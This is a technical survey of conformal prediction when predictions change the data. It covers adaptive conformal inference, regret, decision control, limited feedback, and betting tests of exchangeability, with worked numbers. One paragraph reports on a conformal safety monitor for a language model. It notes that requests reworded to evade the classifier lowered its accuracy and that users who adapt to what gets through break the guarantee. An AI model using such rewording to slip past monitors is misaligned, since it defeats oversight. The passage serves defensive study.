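A probability forecast is calibrated if, among all cases with a forecast of 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. Perdomo proves that an operator can always learn forecasts that are calibrated on the data those forecasts produce, however sensitive the data are to the forecasts. The data may even change abruptly at a cut-off, as when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted score falls below a fixed level.

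The theorem assumes that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts change outcomes but not inputs. It also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own inputs and forecast. This excludes congestion, where one driver's journey depends on the forecasts that other drivers receive.

The method uses an online algorithm that keeps its accumulated calibration error small whatever outcomes follow. After n rounds, the operator has n predictors and draws one at random for each new case. Their errors nearly cancelled over the n rounds, so the random mixture is nearly calibrated too. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

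The randomness is necessary in some environments. Suppose the probability of a 1 is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0.01 below it for higher ones. Every fixed forecast is off by 0.01. But if the operator tosses a coin to choose between forecasting 0.5 and a number just above it, the probability of a 1 is about 0.51 in the first case and 0.49 in the second, which averages to about 0.5 and so matches the average forecast.

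These forecasts are calibrated but almost useless. Each outcome is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a 90% prediction set must contain both. If the operator announced 0 instead, only 1% of outcomes would be 1s, and the set {0} would have 99% coverage. Perdomo uses this example to show that a calibrated predictor can have the highest expected squared error of any predictor. Its error here is 0.25, while forecasts of 0 or 1 have an error of 0.01.

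He also proves that calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes are approximately stable if the calibration holds across enough groups of cases. This does not contradict the impossibility result for L ≥ 1 because, as Mahrous and Di Pietro point out, calibration concerns probabilities, whereas a useful prediction set must exclude at least one possible outcome. The coin-toss example illustrates this difference.

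But the two results also differ in how close to stable the predictor must be. In the two hard environments, a forecast of 0.5 is wrong by only 0.00005, which is too small an error for the operator to detect. Retraining would reduce its squared error by less than a hundred-millionth. By that measure it is almost perfectly stable, although the exactly stable forecasts are 0.99995 and 0.00005. An operator can therefore always learn an almost stable forecast, even when the operator can't tell from the data whether the exactly stable one is near 0 or near 1.

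Performative risk control is compatible with the impossibility result for another reason. It guarantees a bound on the risk under whichever threshold is in use, and it can keep the safest threshold if the data don't justify a less conservative one. For prediction sets, the safest threshold returns every possible answer.

An operator who can choose the predictor can also get small, valid prediction sets by making people more predictable, which may harm them. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the rate made default almost certain, a set containing only "defaults" would almost always contain the true outcome.

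## Guarantees on the long-run error rate

Widening the sets requires a limit on how strongly people react, and retraining until the system settles requires reactions that follow a fixed pattern. An operator who can assume neither can still count misses and adjust the sets to control long-run coverage, the share of rounds over a long sequence in which the set contained the true answer. Barber and Tibshirani describe long-run coverage as a weaker guarantee for cases where the distribution may shift by a large and unknown amount.

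### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working error level that changes after every round. At a level of 0.1 the system builds an ordinary 90% set from past scores, and at 0.05 it builds a 95% set. When the operator sees the true answer, the level changes:

new level = old level + γ × (α − error)

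Here the error is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stays near one value only if about one round in ten is a miss.

If the level falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer. If it rises above 1, the set is empty. The proof needs only these two conventions and some arithmetic:

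1. Below 0 the set can't miss, so the next update raises the level. Above 1 the set always misses, so the next update lowers it. A single update moves the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Add up the updates over T rounds. The intermediate levels cancel, which leaves: last level − first level = γ × (αT − number of misses).
3. Step 1 limits the left side. Dividing by γT shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most (m + γ)/(γT), where m is the larger of the first level and one minus the first level.

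With γ = 0.005 and a first level of 0.1, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T). That is 0.181 after 1,000 rounds and 0.018 after 10,000.

This bound applies equally to too many misses and too few, but the same sum gives a much tighter limit on excess misses. The level starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.005, so there can be at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 more misses than αT. After 1,000 rounds, the sets have therefore missed at most 121 times, or in 12.1% of rounds.

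The argument doesn't use probability, so it holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent sees each set before choosing the outcome. It covers pedestrians who swerve when the car's safety tube shrinks, applicants who rearrange their finances, and outcomes that always contradict the forecast, for which retraining never converges. The operator doesn't need likelihood ratios or a limit on the reaction, but does need to see every outcome.

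Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, with the counties ordered by time zone from east to west. With a fixed α, coverage dropped well below 90% for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, and in the election data at each change of time zone. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over 500 trading days or 300 counties, varied about as much as it would if each round had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Coverage swung much more widely when they changed the score by no longer dividing the volatility errors by the predicted volatility. The prediction sets had no effect on stock prices or votes in these tests, so support for using the method under feedback comes from the proof.

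### What an average leaves out

A system can meet a long-run coverage target of 90% without looking at any data. It can return every possible answer in 90% of rounds and the empty set in the other 10%, though none of these sets would be useful.

Adaptive conformal inference comes close to this strategy when γ is large. With γ = 10, the bound shrinks from 181/T to 1.09/T. But a miss at level 0.1 lowers the level to −8.9, so the next nine sets contain every possible answer. A tight bound on long-run coverage is therefore not evidence that the sets are informative.

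The guarantee also gives no probability for the next case. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) studies a version that adjusts the score threshold directly, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a hit. The paper proves that with a constant step size, coverage for the next case will be 0% infinitely often and 100% infinitely often. This happens even with a fixed model and independent draws from one distribution, where split conformal prediction would have marginal coverage of at least 90% in every round. With small steps these extremes may be very rare, but coverage never settles at the target.

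Gibbs and Candès prove a bound for single rounds. In the ideal case, where past scores give the right threshold for every level and the distribution doesn't shift, the bound with γ = 0.005 allows a typical deviation of five percentage points from the target. The theorem assumes that the environment's state changes on its own, which excludes feedback.

Misses can also come in long runs. After 1,800 consecutive hits, the level has risen from 0.1 to 1 and the sets are tiny, so more than 220 consecutive misses can follow before the sets grow to include every answer. Something like this could happen if a laboratory's policy picked easy compounds for a long time and then began to explore. The misses could also all fall on one group of people who make up 10% of cases, if the sets were right for everyone else. The adaptive method's loss of coverage in the active-learning test with 70 queries is consistent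 with its theorem, which doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular query.

### Steps, windows and groups

Shrinking the steps over time can reduce the swings. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the step in round t is proportional to, for example, t to the power −0.6, the threshold converges to the correct one and coverage in each round converges to the target. Long-run coverage still converges to the target for every sequence, but the bound on the gap between them shrinks more slowly. For scores between 0 and 1 and a first step of 1, the bound is about five percentage points after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.2 points for a constant step of 0.05.

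When the policy changes, small steps make the threshold slow to adjust. The operator can reset the step to a larger value after a change, and long-run coverage still holds as long as resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast.

Protecting against periods with too many misses requires a guarantee for shorter windows of time. Summing the updates over a window instead of the whole sequence shows that adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 can have at most 202 excess misses in any window. In a window of 1,000 rounds, that many could still raise the miss rate by about 20 percentage points. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès combine several copies of the method with different values of γ. Yang, Kim and Park (2026) report in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*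 that this gives a guarantee for all windows of a chosen length if the distribution of scores is smooth enough, but introduces some bias in long-run coverage. Later work by Bhatnagar and colleagues covers windows of every length at once.

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) describes a method for groups that keeps a separate number for each group. The threshold for a case is the sum of the numbers for the groups it belongs to, and each hit or miss changes all of those numbers. Groups may overlap, and the operator can define them by anything known before the prediction, including the system's own history. All rounds since the latest policy change could therefore form a group. The coverage gap for a group that appears in G of T rounds is at most of order √T/G, so over 10,000 rounds a group must appear far more than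 100 times for the bound to be informative.

Ramalingam and colleagues also study a requirement that rules out the trivial strategy. Coverage must be close to the target among all rounds with the same threshold. A system that alternates between including all answers and including none fails, because its coverage is 100% at one threshold and 0% at the other.

### Regret when the data react

The usual measure of performance in online learning is regret, the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For thresholds, the standard loss is the pinball loss. With a 90% target, each unit the threshold falls below the true score adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit above it adds 0.1. The best fixed threshold is then the 90th percentile of the scores.

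Low regret does not ensure coverage. Ramalingam and colleagues give an example in which the target coverage is 50%, the true scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the system's thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. Every prediction set misses, but each threshold is only 0.1 too low, so the system's loss is 0.05 per round, compared with an average of 0.125 for the best fixed threshold. They also prove that, if the scores are spread out smoothly, low regret within each group of rounds that share a threshold is equivalent to coverage within each group. The smoothness condition excludes an opponent who always puts the true score just above the threshold.

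When people react to the prediction sets, regret has a further problem, because it evaluates the fixed choice on the sequence that occurred. A fixed radius of 1.2 metres looks better on pedestrian paths recorded while the car used a 2-metre safety tube, but it would have been too narrow if the car had used it. The recorded paths don't show this because the pedestrians were responding to a car with the wider tube.

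In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) say that the usual regret comparison assumes the opponent reacts to the player's real moves while the player secretly makes different ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds that this comparison has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts. An algorithm could achieve low regret by provoking reactions that make every alternative look bad.

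Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the system's loss with the loss it would have had if it had made one fixed choice from the start. They prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret small against every opponent, using an opponent that sets the losses based only on the system's first action. If that was a certain action, the loss is 1 in every later round whatever the system does, and otherwise it is 0. A system that starts with the wrong action therefore cannot recover, although its ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

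The situation improves if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, because the system can then hold each choice for a batch of more than m rounds and learn only from the batch's average loss. Earlier choices affect only the first m rounds of each batch. With batching, an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like √T can have policy regret that grows like T to the power 2/3, using batches of roughly 100 rounds in a sequence of a million. Limited memory is again an assumption about how people react, and long-run coverage needs no such assumption.

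### Steering actions instead of sets

A car that avoids every position in a prediction set may swerve or stop because of a pedestrian who is nowhere near its path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the update to the action itself. A single setting controls how bold the system is, and after each round

new setting = old setting + η × (α − loss)

where the loss lies between 0 and 1 and α is now the average loss the user will accept. Losses above α make the system more cautious.

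A prediction set can always be made cautious enough to avoid errors, because the set of all answers can't miss. For actions, the guarantee instead needs the assumption that there is some cautious setting such that, whenever the system stays at or below it for K rounds in a row, the average loss over those rounds is at most α, whatever the surroundings do. Lekeufack and colleagues call such a system "eventually safe". Using K rounds allows for systems that take time to respond, such as a robot that needs to brake or turn.

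Given this premise, after t rounds (with t at least K),

average loss ≤ α + (first setting − safe setting)/(ηt) + K/t

The proof again sums the updates. The setting can't drop more than Kη below the safe one. To get there, it would have to spend K rounds in the safe range, and over those rounds the losses are too small to lower it further. If the first setting is 0.5 above the safe one, η is 0.01 and K is 20, the excess is at most seven percentage points after 1,000 rounds. The update doesn't use the safe setting, so the operator needs to know only that one exists.

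In the first experiment, a simulated robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians taken from drone video. The update controlled how much weight the planner gave to keeping its distance, with a target average of at least two metres from the nearest person. With η at 100 or more, the robot arrived in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A planner that kept the robot outside adaptive prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and collided with someone. With η = 50, the new method also had a collision, although its average distance was 3.3 metres. Average distance is a poor measure of safety because one close encounter hardly changes it.

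These pedestrians were recorded, so they couldn't react to the robot. When large prediction sets left the comparison planner no route and it stood still, people sometimes walked into it. Standing still was therefore unsafe in this simulation, though it might be safe among real people, who can step aside. Whether a system is eventually safe depends on how others behave around it, so establishing this again requires knowing the feedback.

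In a second simulation, the action did affect the loss. A robot picked items from a conveyor belt, and each grasp failed with a probability of 0.2 times the belt's speed. The limit was 5% failures, so the right speed was 0.25, which the controller wasn't given. Over 1,000 runs it did as well as a controller that was given this speed, while two standard learning algorithms exceeded the limit. A simulated trading agent also kept its losses within a yearly limit of 25%. The theorem doesn't cover profits, however, and with poor forecasts the agent's returns were not the best.

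In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) consider feedback explicitly, since a robot's actions determine what it observes next. Their simulated car predicts how close other vehicles will come and adds a conformal margin to the prediction. When the result passes a limit, the car switches from a fast driving policy to a safe one. They trained both policies at 20 to 30 metres per second and tested them with speeds of up to 40. Drives lasted 40 seconds unless the car crashed. The fast policy averaged 19 seconds per drive at 35 metres per second, and the switching policy averaged 38 seconds at 24 metres per second. But the guarantee limits how often the distance prediction fails, not how often the car crashes, and some drives still ended in a collision.

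### Outcomes that the system doesn't always see

All these updates require feedback on whether each round was a hit or a miss. Many also use the true answer to refit the model or its scores, but a system may never receive that answer. Three methods from 2026 work with less information.

Yang and colleagues study systems that see the true answer only if the prediction set contains it, as in document search. An earlier method by Ge and colleagues for this setting assumed independent draws from one distribution, whereas Yang and colleagues allow an opponent who reacts to past sets. Their algorithm chooses at random among K thresholds and gradually favours those with lower losses, which depend on set size and whether the set misses the answer. If the set contains the answer, the algorithm can calculate the loss for every threshold, but otherwise it learns only that every smaller set would also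 have missed.

They bound the excess of the miss rate over α by the average regret plus a further term, which they examined only in experiments. The main part of that term equals the excess, so the bound as stated is circular. Comparing against the threshold that includes every answer gives a valid bound. That threshold never misses on any sequence, so the comparison holds even when the policy changes the data. With α = 0.1, a miss adds 0.72 more to the loss than a hit does, apart from a size penalty that vanishes as T grows, so low regret forces the miss rate down.

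With 20 thresholds and 50,000 rounds, as in one of the paper's tests, the largest term in the regret bound still allows a miss rate of about 14%. As the number of rounds grows, the bound falls towards zero rather than the 10% target, so it doesn't imply that the prediction sets will be small. In the tests, the method's miss rate approached the target on images and stayed below it on the airfoil data, where its sets were larger than those of a method given every answer.

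*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias et al., 2026) assumes that the system learns only whether its choice succeeded and what it cost. For example, a ride-sharing platform that asks some drivers about a request sees whether one of them took the ride, but not who else would have. The algorithm weights success against cost and picks the option with the best estimated balance of the two. It raises the weight on success after a failure and lowers it after a success. It asks every driver when the weight is at its upper limit and nobody when it is at its lower limit.

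The success rate then approaches its target on every sequence. With a 90% target, costs between 0 and 1 and a planned length of T rounds, the gap is at most about 10/√T, or 10 percentage points for 10,000 rounds and one point for a million. Costs have a guarantee only when the rounds are independent draws from one distribution, and the excess over the lowest-cost valid strategy then grows roughly like √(nT) for n options. Gollapudi and colleagues cite proofs that no method can have such a guarantee under arbitrary shifts, even with full information.

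Standard algorithms clip the weight at its limits, which erases the record of any further failures. In a simulation with a 50% target, a cheap option that had always worked failed from round 800 to round 1,300. The standard version kept choosing that option because the option's past record still looked good, and its success rate never recovered. The new algorithm switched to the option that always succeeds and returned to the target. At the other extreme, the new algorithm deliberately fails by asking nobody, which saves money when the success rate has been above target but makes little sense for a user who wants at least 90%.

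A system may also get no feedback on its predictions. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that can either return a set or ask for the true answer in each round. Over T rounds, it queries at random in a fraction of about T^(−1/3) of them and uses the answers to estimate how every threshold would have performed. With a million rounds and 32 thresholds, it queries 1% of the cases, and expected coverage is at most 4.7 percentage points below the level the user sets, even counting each query as a miss. With 10,000 rounds, the shortfall can be 22 points. A bank makes a similar query when it approves some applicants at random to learn whether they repay, although the loan itself may affect the outcome.

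Skalse and colleagues tested the method as a safety monitor that sorts requests to a language model into one safe and 13 risky categories. The underlying classifier correctly classified 79% of ordinary requests but only 59% of those reworded to evade it. Coverage stayed above the theoretical bound on both. Adaptive conformal inference needed somewhat smaller sets for the same coverage, but it received every true label, while the new method received about 5% of them.

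The theorem requires the sequence of cases to be fixed in advance, though it can be chosen to be as hard as possible. The reworded requests meet this condition because they came from an existing data set. The condition fails when users watch which requests get through and reword the next one accordingly.

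## Testing whether the data are still exchangeable

Long-run coverage does not guarantee coverage for the next case. The standard guarantee for a single case requires exchangeability, and the scores that conformal prediction already computes can provide evidence that the data are not exchangeable.

### One p-value per case

Suppose the true answers arrive one at a time, and the software compares each new score with all the scores so far. The conformal p-value of the new case is the share of scores larger than its own, plus a random fraction of the share equal to its own. The new score is included in the equal share. If the newest of ten scores is the third largest, two are larger, so the p-value is a random number between 0.2 and 0.3. A small p-value means the case fits the model unusually badly. A 90% prediction set misses the true answer roughly when the p-value is 0.1 or less.

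If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The proof applies the rank argument for coverage to each case in turn, starting with the last. With ten cases, the tenth p-value is uniform whatever the unordered collection contains. Even if we know which case came tenth, the other nine are still in random order, so the ninth p-value is uniform whatever the tenth was. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first.

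### Betting against exchangeability

No betting strategy can be expected to make money on independent uniform numbers at fair odds. In 2003, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman used this fact to test exchangeability. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of wealth and, before seeing each p-value, chooses a nonnegative payoff function f whose average over [0, 1] is 1. A p-value of p then multiplies the wealth by f(p). With f(p) = 1.5 − p, a p-value of 0.1 raises the wealth by 40% and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40%.

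Under exchangeability, the expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it. This makes the wealth process a martingale, called a conformal test martingale. If small p-values become too common, the bet on them starts to win more than it loses.

The gambler may learn from past p-values. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) describes a rule that switches between betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) also describes betting according to a histogram of past p-values. But the gambler may not use the raw data. Vovk notes that with the raw data, a wealth process is fair under every exchangeable distribution only if it never changes.

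Ville's inequality limits false alarms. For any c above 1, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100. The game is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1. If the gambler has reached 100 by a given time with probability q, the expected wealth at that time is at least 100q, so q is at most 1%.

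An operator can therefore check the wealth after every case and raise an alarm if it reaches 100. If the data are exchangeable, the chance of ever raising this alarm is at most 1%. Ordinary tests lose this guarantee when they are repeated. Sixty independent monthly tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, have a 45% chance of producing at least one.

Vovk ran such a test on the 9,298 postal digits. The wealth grew to 4.71 × 10¹⁸ with the digits in their original order, but ended at 0.0142 after they were shuffled. Vovk judged that retraining was already clearly desirable after about 2,400 images. Yet Shafer and Vovk's prediction sets had missed at the intended 5% rate over the first 7,291 images, so a betting test can detect changes that haven't reduced overall coverage.

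### Delay after a long quiet period

The shuffled digits also illustrate a weakness, which is that wealth usually shrinks while the data are exchangeable. The game is fair on average because rare large gains balance frequent small losses. From 0.0142, wealth would have to grow about 7,000-fold to reach 100.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, give an example where the delay in detecting a change is at least about 9% of the quiet period before it, once that period is long. A change after 100,000 quiet cases would go undetected for at least about 9,000 more. To shorten the delay, they divide the initial unit of wealth among many gamblers who start at different times. The gambler who starts at the change has no earlier losses to recover, and Ville's inequality still holds because the total stake is 1.

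If the data are independent and their distribution changes once, after T cases, the full method detects the change with a delay of roughly log T divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new distribution differs from the old. For normal data whose mean shifts by one standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5, so the delay is about 23 cases when T = 100,000.

An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms can instead use CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts, two standard methods that Vovk adapts. Both measure how much the wealth has grown since earlier times rather than since the start. With a threshold of 10,000, the expected time to the first false alarm is at least 10,000 cases.

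### When the system changes its policy on purpose

All these tests also raise an alarm when the operator changes the data deliberately. The laboratory's move to 70% hard compounds tripled the miss rate of its uncorrected sets to 30%. A gambler who triples their wealth whenever the p-value is at most 0.1, and otherwise multiplies it by 7/9, would typically reach 100 after about 30 new compounds, if there were many old scores to compare them with. Even the more cautious policy with 10% hard compounds, which raised coverage to 94%, would cause an alarm after about 450 compounds if the gambler bet that misses would be too rare. The laboratory already knew that it had changed its policy, so it would learn nothing from either alarm.

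Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, correct for the expected change by weighting each old case by its likelihood ratio. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 calibration compounds have errors at least as large as that of a new hard compound, and all 60 are hard. The new compound's ordinary p-value is about 0.06. Each hard compound has a weight of 3.5 out of a total of 1,003.5, so the new compound's weighted p-value is about 0.21, which is not unusual.

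If the weights are right and compounds bind as before, each weighted p-value is uniform. Betting against that uniformity therefore tests only for what the weights don't account for, such as an error in the weights or a change in how compounds bind.

Ville's inequality also requires the p-values to be independent, which the weights alone don't ensure. The first four versions of the paper did not account for this. The fifth adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which each new case may depend on the past values but not on their order. The paper's counterexample has three cases, each 0 or 1, and the first two are fair coin tosses. If they differ, the third repeats the second, and otherwise it is another fair toss. Each weighted p-value is uniform on its own, but a gambler who bets on a small third p-value only when the second was below one half has an expected gain of 8.3% on that bet.

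A laboratory satisfies this condition if it refits its model after every result, using a method that ignores the order of the results. Refitting only after every tenth result generally violates the condition, because the laboratory's next choice then depends on which results arrived before the last refit.

The software in *WATCH* also departs from the theorem by comparing all new cases with one fixed calibration set once it starts using weights. The sampling error in that set then affects every p-value. If the set happens to give true coverage of only 80%, a well-chosen bet on misses would reach 100 after about 100 cases, even with exchangeable data. Prinster and colleagues therefore say the test also checks whether the calibration set is large enough.

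### Experiments with the weighted test

The software runs a second, unweighted test on the inputs alone. When that test detects a change, the software starts estimating weights for the main test, using a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones. The researchers created the changes by resampling or altering data, so the experiments don't include a system that responds to its own predictions.

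In the first experiment, the model predicted medical spending for 3,000 people, and the mix of people changed after the first 500. Coverage of the ordinary 90% sets rose, but the unweighted test raised an alarm. The weighted test didn't, and the weighted sets became narrower while keeping their coverage. These results are averages over 200 runs.

In an image experiment, the researchers brightened some of the test pictures. The unweighted test raised an alarm at the mildest level, with more than half the pictures unaltered. The weighted test reacted at a middle level but raised an alarm only at the strongest, with 30% of the pictures unaltered.

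A third experiment changed the relation between inputs and answers after 100 cases. The table shows how many more cases passed before an alarm, averaged over 200 runs, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%. The last column shows the results for an earlier method that tests the sets' miss rate directly.

| Data | Weighted betting | Unweighted betting | Testing the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
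| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Adding weights hardly slowed detection. Betting on p-values was more than three times as fast as testing the miss rate, probably in part because it uses the whole distribution of scores. But for the same reason, it can raise alarms over changes that don't reduce coverage.

Running the two tests together helps identify the cause of an alarm. If only the main test raises one, the likely cause is a change in how the answers depend on the inputs. If both do, *WATCH* attributes the alarm to a change in the inputs too extreme to correct. This rule worked in the experiments, where each change was of one kind, but feedback often causes both kinds at once. A bank that lowers its cut-off gets different borrowers and may also change their risk of default, and the rule would attribute the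 alarm to the inputs.

### Models that adapt while someone monitors them

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting systems that use the same errors to update themselves and to raise alarms. At each step the systems forecast the next 96 values, so the outcomes for two consecutive forecasts share 95 values. In a simulation with no change to detect and a correctly specified score, this overlap alone increased the number of runs in which the test's wealth reached 20 from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. If the test were valid, Ville's inequality would limit the average to three. Using only every 96th forecast made the test valid again for that score.

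Adaptation can also hide a real change. When the researchers introduced a lasting shift, one detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the errors of the original, frozen model, but never raised one when it monitored the adapted model's errors. Monitoring the hits and misses of adaptive conformal inference would have a similar flaw, because the updates push the miss rate back towards its target. An operator can avoid this by computing the test scores from a frozen copy of the model, although the policy may still affect which cases arrive.

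### What a quiet test can miss

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing a change, so low wealth doesn't establish that the data are exchangeable. The gambler may be betting on the wrong pattern. The test may also miss a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same, as when errors grow for one group of patients and shrink equally for another.

Small changes take a long time to detect. If coverage fell from 90% to 88%, even the best bet on misses would typically need about 2,200 cases to multiply its starting stake by 100. A slow drift is harder still to detect if the software adds new cases to the comparison set, because each case is then compared with others that have already drifted.

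The test also can't use unobserved outcomes, so the wealth process in a bank's test could stay flat while the risk of the applicants it rejects doubles.

A system's success can even trigger an alarm. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If doctors give the high-risk patients extra appointments and this keeps them well, the model seems to overestimate risk, even though its predictions of what would have happened without the appointments may still be accurate.

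### After an alarm

An alarm doesn't identify which assumption failed, so the operator has to investigate before choosing a response. The easiest thing to check is whether the software recorded its selection probabilities correctly. If wrong weights are the only problem, correcting them restores the weighted coverage guarantee without new data.

If the answers themselves have changed, the operator can freeze the policy, wait for people's behaviour to settle, and recalibrate on new cases. This restores marginal coverage for that policy. The new cases should come from after the alarm, because those that triggered it are likely to have unusual scores. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses conformal test martingales to decide when to retrain a model, but retraining alone doesn't restore the coverage guarantee.

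Returning to the previous policy is faster than waiting for new data, and it restores the old guarantee if the old conditions return too. They may not, because applicants who have already rearranged their finances may not change them back. An operator who can't wait for new data can widen the prediction sets or switch to adaptive updates. Widening the sets gives a guarantee only if the assumed limit on applicants' reaction to the policy is right, and adaptive updates control only the long-run error rate.

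The operator can test whether predictions are changing outcomes by randomising the predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions to each case at random and compare the outcomes. If the default rate is 10% after one prediction and 15% after the other, their formula gives a sample size of about 340 cases per group at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 10% and 11%, it gives about 7,200. Reliable detection would take more cases, because at these sample sizes the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would detect it about half the time. The experiment can show whether the operator needs a method that allows for reactions to predictions, but it doesn't restore coverage.

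Responding to alarms automatically can itself make forecasts diverge. In the study by Han and colleagues, one system responded to each alarm partly by resetting its estimate of its uncertainty. When it received outcomes immediately, its forecasts diverged in 60 of 450 runs, compared with 1 of 450 without the reset.

Once the operator has responded, the test can start again with a wealth of 1. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so ten runs with a threshold of 100 have up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the total at 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 1,000 for each run.
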